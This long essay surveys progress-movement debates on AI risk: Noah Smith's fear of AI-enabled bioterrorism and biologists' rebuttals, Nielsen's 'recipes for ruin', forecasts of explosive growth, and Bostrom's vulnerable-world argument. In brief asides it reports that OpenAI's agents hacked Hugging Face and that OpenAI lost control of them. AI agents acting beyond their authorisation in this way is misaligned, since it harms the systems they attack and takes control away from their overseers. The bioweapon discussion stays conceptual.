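In March 2026, Smith put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10 percent, in an interview with Liron Shapira titled *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. In December he had told Shapira that the chance of extinction was 0.1 percent, and he now said he would have put the chance of collapse at perhaps 1 percent at that time. He expected AI to develop from a chatbot into a genie and then into a god. Nearly all of the increase came from the genie, and his estimate for the god had barely changed.

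Smith used "genie" to mean a highly intelligent system that can act by itself but has no stable aims of its own. It grants wishes, including those of someone who wants everybody dead. Smith thought a god would have little reason to kill people, whereas some people plainly do want to kill others. The economist Chad Jones had similarly told him that the very bad effects of AI now seemed likely to arrive before the very good ones.

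This also means much of the argument between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander does not apply to Smith's fear. A genie can be dangerous without wanting to dominate or having a mistaken goal, because someone it obeys could misuse it. Pinker also takes bioterrorism seriously, but he and Smith disagree about how bad it could get, which is mainly a question about biology.

The 10 percent figure has a weak basis. Smith said he had argued with the best AI models, whose estimates began at about 1.5 percent, and "badgered" them until they reached 10. Pressing a model with arguments from only one side mostly shows how far its answer can be pushed. Smith had also seen a 2023 survey in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and around 10 percent, and decided that people should act as if the second group were right. That is a sensible precaution, but it does not make 10 percent the better estimate.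 In August, Smith's *Here's how we're all going to die* gave AI-enabled bioterrorism a 10 percent chance of bringing down civilization and a 30 percent chance of causing world-changing destruction. He said these figures were off the top of his head.

### The biologists' objection

The August essay begins with a scenario set in 2029. A 16-year-old boy, rejected by a girl, finds a Chinese model without safeguards, which designs a hundred viruses and gets an unlicensed lab to mail them to him. Five of them work. They spread for two months before anyone falls ill, too late for vaccines to help most people, and the 10 percent of humanity who survive cannot keep civilization going.

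Claus Wilke, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who has designed viruses on a computer, wrote a sharp reply, which Belshaw quotes at length and approvingly in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke mainly argues that the more lethal a virus is, the less contagious it tends to be. Ordinary H3N2 flu spreads easily because it attaches to cells high in the airway. H5N1 bird flu attaches deep in the lungs, which makes the disease more severe but harder to pass on. Nobody has done the basic science needed to combine high lethality with easy spread, and Wilke compares the belief that AI could skip that work to religion. He thinks Covid was close to the worst a virus can do, because it was mild enough in most people that they kept spreading it. He is confident that, for at least a few decades, nobody needs to worry about an AI-designed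 virus killing millions.

Smith replies that diseases from Europe and Africa killed perhaps 90 percent of the people of the Americas, and that a designer could make a disease deadly on purpose, which doesn't happen in nature. The American example shows that disease can ruin a civilization, but those deaths came from many diseases over more than a century, along with war and enslavement. A closer case is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control its rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits that caught it, and it spread across much of the continent. Within a few years milder strains took over, because rabbits that lived longer passed the virus to more mosquitoes. So a virus can be extremely lethal and still spread widely for a time, although the tradeoff Wilke describes eventually appeared.

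The tradeoff is also weaker when people spread a disease long before they feel ill. HIV kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, and it spread around the world because its carriers stayed well for years. But it needs intimate contact to spread. Smith's scenario requires a virus that is as deadly as untreated HIV, as easy to catch as Covid, and free of symptoms for weeks. No known virus has all these properties.

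Smith's explanation of why AI became so good at code also raises a difficulty for his worry about bioterrorism. He wrote that machines will replace people wherever data are plentiful, results are easy to check, and no physical bottleneck slows the work. Designing a virus that spreads among people currently meets none of these conditions, since a would-be terrorist can't test its spread without releasing it. Smith cites Stanford researchers who used an AI model to design 16 viruses that infect bacteria, some of which killed *E. coli* better than the natural virus they were based on. That is impressive, but a laboratory can test such viruses repeatedly on dishes of bacteria.

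In Smith's scenario, the AI makes up for the lack of testing by making many attempts. If each design has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is about 63 percent. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is only about 1 percent. Nobody knows whether either figure is close to the real one. Wilke would presumably guess lower than both. In *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, eurydicelives quotes him saying that when he tries a promising new computer method in biology, he assumes by default that it won't work.

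Smith has a better argument about timing, which he made with the technologist Ramez Naam in December. Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, say that society will need years to build its defenses, so what AI can do by then matters more than what it can do today. Because the human body can't be patched like faulty code, they want to prevent dangerous viruses from being made. They also cite a survey in which the median expert expected AI to match a team of top virologists on troubleshooting tests in 2030. AI had already done so in April 2025, before the survey came out. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts measured in decades, including Wilke's, although the experts' mistake was about a test, and they may still be right about laboratory work.

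Biologists disagree. Smith and Naam quote Esvelt, the biologist behind SecureDNA, asking colleagues to stop saying confidently that nothing biological could bring down civilization. He pointed out that people who knew of a way would keep quiet. The scientist Sam Rodriques thinks people have badly misjudged the risk and that the benefits to medicine will be much larger. Both could be right if the benefits are nearly certain and the catastrophe is unlikely.

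In the August scenario, Smith says that vaccines would come too late because nobody would notice the viruses until people began to die. This seems too pessimistic. It is true if only doctors are looking, but laboratories that routinely sequence the genetic material in sewage could find a new virus while its carriers still felt well. The extra time would matter a great deal, because a thousand infections that double every three days would reach about a billion in two months. Smith and Naam do list early detection among the defenses they want, along with ways to sterilize indoor air.

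### What Smith thinks the safety debate lacks

Smith shares the worried camp's conclusion but dislikes how it argues. In the March interview he told Shapira that Yudkowsky and his allies had achieved nothing in policy because they addressed Washington as though it were an internet forum for rationalists. In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had brought AI risk to national television, Smith wrote on Noahpinion that AI researchers seldom think hard about how a superintelligence would kill people and assume that anything smart enough could find a way. He thought the public was right to ask how a computer program could actually kill people, and he gave bioweapons as an example.

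A detailed story can persuade people without being likely, as the Linda the bank teller experiments show. But it also gives experts specific claims to criticize, and Wilke's reply is more useful than most criticism of AI doom because Smith had been specific. Their exchange comes fairly close to what Tyler Cowen asked for when he told people worried about AI to join the discourse of science.

Smith also argued that people worried about AI have to get China to cooperate. He thought it was reasonable to object that Chinese companies would overtake American ones that slowed down, since the American lead was small. The problem is worse in his own scenario, because the teenager uses a Chinese model that is already behind the best ones, so he could still do it if only American companies slowed down. Guarding the labs would help no matter which country built the model, and Smith prioritizes that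 over a slowdown, which he said would "probably help" too.

### Nielsen and the recipes for ruin

Nielsen began to worry earlier than Smith and for a more general reason. He worked on artificial intelligence from 2011 to 2015 and wrote an online textbook on neural networks. He later began to doubt that he should have, and considered taking the book down and becoming an activist against AI. In their 2018 Atlantic article, he and Collison reported that scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades saw little improvement, although spending on science had grown enormously. That finding is compatible with his worry, because science can become less productive and still eventually discover something terrible.

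In his 2024 essay on wise optimism, Nielsen fears a "recipe for ruin," a simple, cheap procedure that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. A way for anyone to start a pandemic on a small budget would qualify, but a nuclear bomb does not, because it takes a large industry and rare materials. If such a recipe existed and one person in 100 million wanted to use it, about 80 people would try. The threat of punishment would not stop all of them, particularly if they expected to die anyway.

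Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons to kill nearly everyone. It had money and trained scientists, but its germ weapons failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people. The case is evidence that some people would use a recipe for ruin, and that capable people have found such weapons very difficult to make. Nielsen thinks they are easier to develop now. He points to researchers who accidentally made a mousepox virus far deadlier.

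Nielsen expects superintelligence to make such recipes arrive sooner, and he agrees with Smith that an obedient system would not solve the problem, since it might take orders from a cult or a dictator. He thinks people who have satisfied themselves that AI will never rebel have answered the wrong question, because the danger lies in how much power the system gives to whoever controls it.

Nielsen expects people to discover such recipes if science continues under present institutions, which he calls "technocratic capitalism." Markets supply some kinds of safety, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and customers want an AI that does as they ask. But as with DNA screening, a company that keeps a stranger from releasing a virus pays for something that benefits everyone, so the market provides too little protection against this kind of danger unless governments or donors step in. Jason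 Crawford's histories of fire and drug safety do not quite cover this case, because the people who bought a toaster or a medicine were also the people at risk.

The best objection to Nielsen is Pinker's point that even an army of Einsteins would have to wait for the results of experiments. Nielsen accepts that such bottlenecks will never disappear, but he replies that AI will remove many of them, for instance by having robots gather data faster, and that new ones will then take their place. This is plausible but hard to turn into a forecast, because it depends on how soon the new bottlenecks appear. However, his fear does not require all of science to speed up, since one shortcut in a dangerous field would be enough to justify it.

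Nielsen also acknowledges relying partly on intuition. He thinks many economists dismiss the danger because they have not learned, as physicists and chemists have, how much power lies hidden in matter. To show how surprising matter can be, he cites Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry but still said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen agrees that people are entitled to ask for more than intuition, but he describes obstacles to providing it, which he calls persuasion paradoxes. If a human can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not take a superhuman mind. A very convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, and responsible people will hesitate to publish instructions for causing one.

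These are real difficulties, but they would make a false alarm just as hard to test as a true one. They also explain why Smith could offer a concrete story and Nielsen largely doesn't. Smith's virus scenario does not depend on a mind beyond human understanding, but because it is concrete, he has to defend it against biologists' objections.

### Yglesias and the two premises

Yglesias became interested in AI safety through people he trusted. In March 2021 he had the journalist Kelsey Piper on his podcast to argue that it deserved attention, and soon afterward he talked with Holden Karnofsky, whom he had known for years, about Karnofsky's turn to the subject. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) adds that by September 2026 he was so used to the idea that he did not make much of Coxon's resignation until it became a national story.

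Yglesias's early writing on AI risk used a popular comparison that many experts avoid. *The case for Terminator analogies* (Yglesias, 2022) sets aside the films' killer androids and recommends Skynet, the military computer that starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, as a decent introduction to the subject. Smith came to think almost the reverse, that a computer with its own reasons to kill people is one of the less urgent dangers. The films clearly illustrate losing control of a powerful system, but they also encourage the assumption, which Pinker attacks, that an intelligent machine will want to conquer.

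By 2024 Yglesias was frustrated with the habit of sorting everyone into doomers and optimists. In *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), he compared AI to electricity. Without any regulation, power companies would cause unacceptable pollution and death, but nobody calls a supporter of utility regulation an electricity doomer. The comparison is useful against name-calling but less useful as a guide to policy, because regulators can measure and reduce the harm from power plants, while human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

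In September 2026 Yglesias reduced the safety view to two premises, that AI will become transformative quickly and that this carries a significant chance of human extinction. Optimists in the progress movement accept the first premise as readily as he does, and most of the bets that follow from it are optimistic. People worried about AI are therefore in an awkward position when Cowen demands that they place financial bets. Yglesias admitted that it was "a little embarrassing" for the safety view to look so much like optimism. He also blamed optimists for calling people doomers and then wondering why they did not behave as if the world were ending.

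Given this admission, the second premise needs its own support. Someone can agree that AI will transform the economy and still reject the danger, as Marc Andreessen does. Yglesias's argument for caution is therefore only as strong as the specific reasons for expecting catastrophe, such as the viruses Smith fears or OpenAI's loss of control over its agents.

Nielsen and Yglesias were worried about AI before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT prompted Smith to write that there was nothing to fear, but he changed his mind when AI began to take actions on computers, about five months before the attack on Hugging Face. He still thinks the older argument about paperclips and alien minds is wrong.

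These writers have kept most of what they believed about progress. Smith says he loves AI in general and wants to see how far technology can take humanity. Nielsen thinks humans have done surprisingly well at solving the problems their inventions create, and says he would leave the worry to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. Yglesias wants AI regulated as a technology that society intends to keep using.

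## How fast AI could make the economy grow

The progress movement began partly from a worry that growth had slowed, so its economists are interested in whether AI will speed it up. They disagree widely. Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Others think there is at least an even chance of explosive growth, with world output rising by 30 percent a year or more, once AI can do most human work. An economy growing at 2.5 percent a year doubles in 28 years, while one growing at 30 percent doubles in less than three.

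People's growth forecasts also affect how dangerous they think AI is. An economy that doubled every three years would leave governments and safety researchers very little time to correct mistakes, whereas gradual change might allow the kind of trial and error that made aviation safe.

### The case for explosive growth

Economists usually explain growth by more workers, more equipment and better ideas. A country can invest to get more equipment but not more workers. AI that could replace a worker would remove this limit, because a company could spend its profits on chips to run more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments that follow from this in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

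Ideas strengthen the effect because everyone can use the same one at once. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *AI and Economic Growth*, points out that equipping a million workers takes a million computers, while one new idea can help any number of them. If an economy doubles its machines and its AI workers, output should double, since the economy could run a second copy of everything. The number of researchers also doubles. New ideas get harder to find over time, but Erdil and Besiroglu use a US estimate which implies that doubling research effort still eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Output therefore rises to about two and a half times its original level, which allows an even larger expansion. By their formula, growth would still accelerate if the second copy added only a little over 60 percent to output.

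Growth could also explode without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does. At that cost, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would reach 30 percent growth. But some estimates of the brain's computing are ten times higher, which would raise the cost tenfold and require the economy to invest everything it produced. Falling chip prices could offset that increase in about eight years if they kept halving every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out the robots needed for physical work.

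Even partial automation could produce a burst of growth. Under one set of assumptions, AI that did 90 percent of tasks almost for free would raise output a hundredfold, provided all the existing workers and equipment moved to the remaining 10 percent. That is growth of about 58 percent a year if it takes ten years, but less than 10 percent a year if it takes fifty, so the growth rate depends on the speed of automation as well as its extent.

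Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to prevent this because the rewards for evading it would be large. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway. The example is better evidence about keeping a technology from foreigners than about restricting its use at home, because an unlicensed AI surgeon in a hospital would be harder to hide than a smuggled blueprint.

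They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Erdil later debated his colleague Matthew Barnett on Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. According to a listener's guide, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

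Cowen's best guess in a Bloomberg column, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), was that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual US growth. By February 2025 he was saying half a point, which he called "very much a guess," and he kept to that figure in the keynote that New Savanna posted in June 2026. Over 50 years, income per person of $80,000 grows to about $215,000 at 2 percent a year and about $275,000 at 2.5 percent. Cowen thinks nothing else on the horizon is likely to do more for growth.

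He notes that even the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. British growth averaged about 0.6 percent a year from 1760 to 1780 and about 2.4 percent in its strongest period, 1831 to 1873. A steel factory might need a railroad nearby, and the railroad needed people to agree on a track width.

*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025) argues that the better AI gets, the more the rest of the economy limits its effect on growth. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines would depend on how fast the Food and Drug Administration approved them. Cowen also points to the cost disease, in which sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day but has to pay them modern wages. As AI makes software and paperwork cheaper, Cowen expects schools, hospitals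 and government to make up more of the economy, and he doubts they will use AI well soon.

Cowen's evidence on talent is more direct. Korea, China and India have brought huge numbers of educated people into the world economy, but American growth was higher in the 1960s than it has been recently. So more intelligence does not automatically mean faster growth, although growth might have fallen further without those people.

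Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Tyler Cowen at the movement's 2024 conference for *Tyler Cowen — The #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He asked what Cowen would have told a farmer in 2000 BC who cited bottlenecks as a reason to doubt that growth could ever reach 2 percent. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would have agreed it would take a long time. The farmer would have been right for more than three thousand years, but he could not have used his argument to predict when that would change. Cowen's estimate has the same problem. It has barely moved since 2023, though AI has improved enormously, and he says it does not depend on pessimism about what AI can do, so it is hard to say what AI would have to do to change it.

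James Pethokoukis listed similar constraints in *AI anxiety*, published in Faster, Please in February 2026, after a viral essay by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the present to the early days of Covid. Companies have to reorganize their data, procedures and training before AI pays off, which can lower measured output at first. Spending also shifts toward work that is hard to automate. Richer people may choose to work less, which would improve their lives without raising GDP. That last constraint matters only while people do most of the work, because an economy of AI workers could grow even if its owners didn't work.

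Jason Crawford expects AI to matter a great deal, but in *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, October 2024) he argues that such changes take a long time. He notes that railroads at first increased the number of horses in America, because goods still had to get from the station to farms and houses. Electric motors arrived in the late 1800s but didn't transform factories until about fifty years later.

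### Weak links

Jones has expressed the bottleneck argument mathematically. Like Cowen, he builds on the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In such a model, every task is essential, so the scarcest one limits total output.

Imagine an economy with two equally important tasks, designing things and building them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which people change the ratio of the two when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is

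Y = 2 / (1/D + 1/B)

where D is the amount of design and B the amount of building. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes design ten times as plentiful, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes it free and unlimited, 1/D falls to zero and output is 2. Unlimited design can therefore at most double output, and any further growth has to come from building faster.

Jones and Tonetti apply a general version of this formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so making all of it free would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at the 0.3 they prefer. They also consider AI that does every job a person could do remotely at a computer, work they value at a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, making that work free would raise output by only about 19 percent.

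This calculation makes the strong assumption that the amount of other work stays fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu assume instead that everyone and everything AI replaces moves to the remaining tasks and does equally well there. The table shows how many times larger output becomes under each assumption when a third of the economy's work becomes free.

| Elasticity of substitution | Other work stays the same | Replaced workers and equipment all move to it |
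|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The truth is probably between the two columns, since a programmer can become an electrician, but not immediately. The elasticity matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure how easily the whole economy swaps machines for workers, which is not quite the same as how easily one task replaces another.

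In Jones and Tonetti's full model, AI also automates research, so new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. Growth in their central case still reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would otherwise be. That gain was 19 percent in the first draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), and they warn in the revised paper that the numbers may change again. If machines across the whole economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the model would accelerate until income became infinite around 2060. But that version of the model already starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year.

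The history behind the model supports part of the argument. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of their later productivity growth would not have happened, even if machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did. However, they got the pace of past automation by asking ChatGPT, and they call this measurement "heroic." When they halve ChatGPT's figures, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

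*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between economists and AI executives to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones underestimates how general AI will be. Jones projects from a century in which some tasks were always slow to automate, but Bayesian Investor expects AI to take over tasks much sooner and push growth to at least 30 percent. Past machines each did a particular job, so data on them may be a poor guide to a machine that can learn many jobs.

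### The debate in *Asterisk*

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI would cause explosive growth with Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy who reviews research on innovation. They defined explosive growth as ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. They assumed that AI could do most or all of the tasks people do, which Besiroglu considered about 80 percent likely this century. On that assumption, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

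Clancy described a simple model in which inventing new technology takes many tasks, all of them essential. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. But invention also gets 1 percent harder each year, so growth stays at a steady 2 percent. Clancy thought this fit the 20th century, when automation advanced constantly and growth did not speed up. In his model, growth explodes only if machines take over tasks much faster or take over all of them.

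Besiroglu argued that AI could automate work faster than earlier machines did. Those machines replaced small pieces of work, and engineers had to redesign factories around them, while one general AI could take over many tasks at once. Computing power can also grow much faster than the number of engineers. He argued that output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if AI could do only three quarters of all tasks, and that investors would work hardest to automate the tasks holding back the rest. Clancy answered that investors had always had an incentive to automate such tasks.

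Clancy's own explanation was "a billion little bottlenecks." Crops take time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and an AI learning a trade may get its data no faster than an apprentice does. Many people prefer live concerts and human teachers. He thought no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but that they would add up.

Besiroglu suggested that companies could spend less time waiting for experiments by running many at once. Instead of launching one rocket, watching it fail and trying again a year later, a company could launch a hundred different designs together. This would work well for rockets with enough money, but it would help less with a disease that takes ten years to develop, because running a thousand trials at once does not shorten any of them. Besiroglu also thought AI could predict some results without a trial. Clancy called such arguments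 speculative.

Besiroglu and Clancy finished closer together than they began. Besiroglu said any figure between 25 and 75 percent would be reasonable. Clancy acknowledged in his newsletter, *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, that fairly mainstream growth models imply explosive growth, but he did not trust economic models so far outside the experience they were built on. His reason for caution is a good one, and it also applies to Jones and Tonetti's forecast for 2075.

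### Productivity, adoption and the laboratories' own figures

So far, national growth figures look closer to the modest forecast. A panelist in the Milken Institute's *The Productivity Shock* (2026) put US growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2 percent and suspected that much of it came from infrastructure investment. If so, that figure overstates what AI has done for productivity, because building a data center adds to GDP before anyone uses it.

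Forecasts for the next decade are also modest. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7. Cowen's forecast of half a point falls between them. Pethokoukis reported that fewer than one in five US business establishments used AI in early 2026. That figure counts every establishment equally, whatever its size, so it measures how widely AI has spread but not how much work it does.

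AI's abilities are changing much faster than these totals. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how many real freelance projects AI can complete to a professional standard. In July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #175* that Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1 percent, up from 4.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The center's director said the increase took place over the previous five months. These results are more informative than most test scores, because an AI that does nine-tenths of a project well but fails at the rest gets no credit. They do not show that the economy has changed, and AI still failed at about five projects in six.

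Medicine shows the gap between what AI can do and how it is used. In the same newsletter, the company UpDoc announced the first AI platform cleared by US regulators to adjust patients' medication, but a physician still has to oversee it. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more of them, and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

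Some of the most striking evidence comes from companies that sell AI. Jones cites a two-hour coding exam at Anthropic on which Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human had. Anthropic wrote the exam and makes the model, so the result deserves less weight than one from an independent test. Shumer, who runs an AI company, claims that AI is helping to build better versions of itself.

The share of AI research that AI can do is probably the most important number for the explosive forecast, because AI research is where growth could feed on itself. Outsiders mostly depend on the laboratories for this figure, and a laboratory can choose what to count. Even an honest figure isn't enough to work out how much faster research would go. If AI did half the work of AI research for free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was 0.5, research would go at most twice as fast if the staff stayed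 in their old roles, and four times as fast if they could all move to the other half. The usefulness of AI's half would depend on the work left to the staff, such as deciding which experiments to run.

### Whether slow growth means low risk

Jones expects slow growth but still worries about catastrophe, arguing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks." In the two-task economy, ten times as much design raises output by 82 percent, but losing nine-tenths of design cuts output by 82 percent, and losing all of it cuts output to zero. AI has to improve nearly every task to bring a boom, but someone could cause a disaster by using it to break just one. Jones's examples are an attack on the financial system and one on a virology lab.

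An AI that could write any program might barely raise measured growth, because making all software free would add only about 2 percent to GDP. But the same AI could break into banks, power grids and laboratories. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in a year that had begun with ordinary growth.

In a February talk summarized by Princeton (2026), Jones and Tonetti suggested that a 75-year delay before explosive growth might give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks. This makes sense for dangers that require AI to run most of the economy, but the delay would not protect against the danger Noah Smith fears most, a terrorist using an AI model that follows his orders.

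A system can also become dangerous before customers or statisticians notice it. One reader in a forum discussion of the economist Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* concluded that how fast AI's abilities improve around the human level matters more for alignment than how fast GDP rises, but could not see how such abilities could develop slowly without economic consequences. Slowly developing abilities probably would affect the economy before long, but a laboratory might use a system internally for months before selling it, so a rise in GDP would be a late warning.

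In his slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones estimates how much a society might reasonably spend to reduce the danger. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, this comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year, without counting future generations. He acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk, and says that $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, would be easy to justify.

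## Whether progress makes civilization sturdier or more fragile

Most people in the progress movement believe that growth makes people safer from disaster as well as richer. If they are right, slowing growth could make a catastrophe more likely, even if it delayed some dangerous inventions. People who worry about existential risk usually agree that progress has removed many ordinary dangers, but they think it has also created a few that could end civilization.

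### What wealth and knowledge have done so far

The optimists start with the fall in death rates. In 1800, more than 40 percent of children died before they turned five, compared with about 4 percent now. Droughts, floods, earthquakes and storms killed roughly half a million people a year in the 1920s and about 50,000 a year in recent decades. Because the world's population also grew about fourfold, an individual's chance of dying this way has fallen by more than 95 percent.

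Storms now kill fewer people mainly because of greater wealth and knowledge. People built sturdier houses and launched satellites that track cyclones, while the storms themselves did not get weaker. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. A powerful cyclone there in 2007 killed a few thousand, because forecasters warned people and many of them had shelters to go to. Bangladesh was still poor in 2007, so the lower death toll owed more to knowledge than to money.

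The optimists then infer that more wealth and knowledge will protect people from dangers nobody has thought of yet. In Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, James Pethokoukis argues that rich countries can deal with problems as they arise and so "don't need perfect foresight and planning." Covid gives him some support. Scientists had a vaccine within a year of identifying the virus, whereas doctors in 1918 did not know that a virus caused the flu.

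David Deutsch gives a more general reason to expect this to continue. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that people can do anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge, so all evils come from a lack of knowledge and problems are soluble. He also thinks new problems are inevitable, so a society that stopped learning would eventually meet one it could not handle. Jason Crawford similarly writes that mastery of nature, including control of energy, materials and disease, leaves people less at the mercy of events.

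Deutsch argues that people could solve any problem given enough time, but they may not have enough time to avert a disaster. Knowledge also protects people only if those in power use it. Between 1959 and 1961, tens of millions of people starved in China, although the world knew how to grow and ship food. The Chinese government's policies did much to cause the famine, and officials concealed how bad it was.

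Death rates also reflect only dangers that have already struck. Economists who study existential risk often assume that humanity has about a 0.1 percent chance of destroying itself each year. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 8 million deaths a year, 160 times as many as natural disasters cause. None of these deaths would appear in the statistics until the year everyone died.

A long run of good years is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. There has been no nuclear war in the roughly 80 years since 1945. If the annual chance of one were 0.1 percent, the chance of going 80 years without one would be about 92 percent. If the annual chance were 1 percent, it would still be about 45 percent. The record can therefore rule out a very high annual risk, but it is little help in distinguishing a 0.1 percent risk from a 1 percent risk.

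### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who proposed differential technology development, gave the best-known version of the argument that progress makes civilization fragile. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inventions that do good, gray balls do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but people cannot put a ball back, because they cannot choose to forget a discovery.

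Bostrom thinks this record is partly due to luck. He asks what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Nobody knew in advance that building a bomb would be hard. Michael Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" are black balls of this kind. Bostrom also considers technologies that would tempt powerful countries to strike first, and technologies that would let millions of people each do a little harm that added up to a disaster.

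*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the movement's Progress Forum, quotes Bostrom's definitions. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one.

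The remedy would be far stronger preventive policing and world governance, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. Progress writers disagree with him most sharply about this. The Progress Forum essay accepts for the sake of argument that the urn contains a black ball but rejects worldwide surveillance. The objection is serious, since a world government that watched everyone could become the permanent dictatorship that existential-risk researchers also fear. But rejecting the remedy would not make the black ball any less dangerous.

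The urn is more open to criticism for treating each invention as separate. A vaccine can make a virus much less dangerous, so drawing one ball can change what another does. If every major invention had a 1 percent chance of being black, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred of them and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. But if earlier inventions made each new one 2 percent less likely to be black than the last, humanity would have about a 61 percent chance of surviving all of them, however many there were. Humanity's long-term survival therefore depends heavily on whether the danger per invention falls, and how fast.

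### Why risk might rise and then fall

Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to answer this with an economic model that he wrote while at Columbia University, four years before his reply to Tyler Cowen. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, starts with the hazard rate, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe per year. In slightly simplified notation,

hazard = k × C^a / H^b

where C is total consumption, H is total spending on safety, k is a constant, and a and b measure how strongly consumption and safety affect the danger. Consumption raises the hazard because producing more means more carbon emissions, more powerful AI and more work with dangerous germs. For illustration, he set a at 0.4 and b at 0.3. Doubling safety spending alone then cuts the hazard by about 19 percent, but doubling both safety spending and consumption raises it by about 7 percent.

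With these values, a society that always spent the same share of its income on safety would become more dangerous as it grew and eventually destroy itself. Aschenbrenner suspected these values fit the real world, because danger has grown over the past century even though people seem to spend a larger share on safety than they used to. He admitted he had found no good data on that spending.

In the model, growth can eventually reduce the danger because richer people want more safety. Someone with three cars gains little from a fourth but still wants to stay alive. Aschenbrenner supposed that a year of life is worth about four times a year's consumption today, or $80,000 to someone who consumes $20,000. Under his assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, someone four times as rich would value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption, or $800,000. People therefore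 move workers and scientists into safety as they get richer, even if they care little about the distant future. The hazard rises at first and then falls toward zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and many think pollution follows one.

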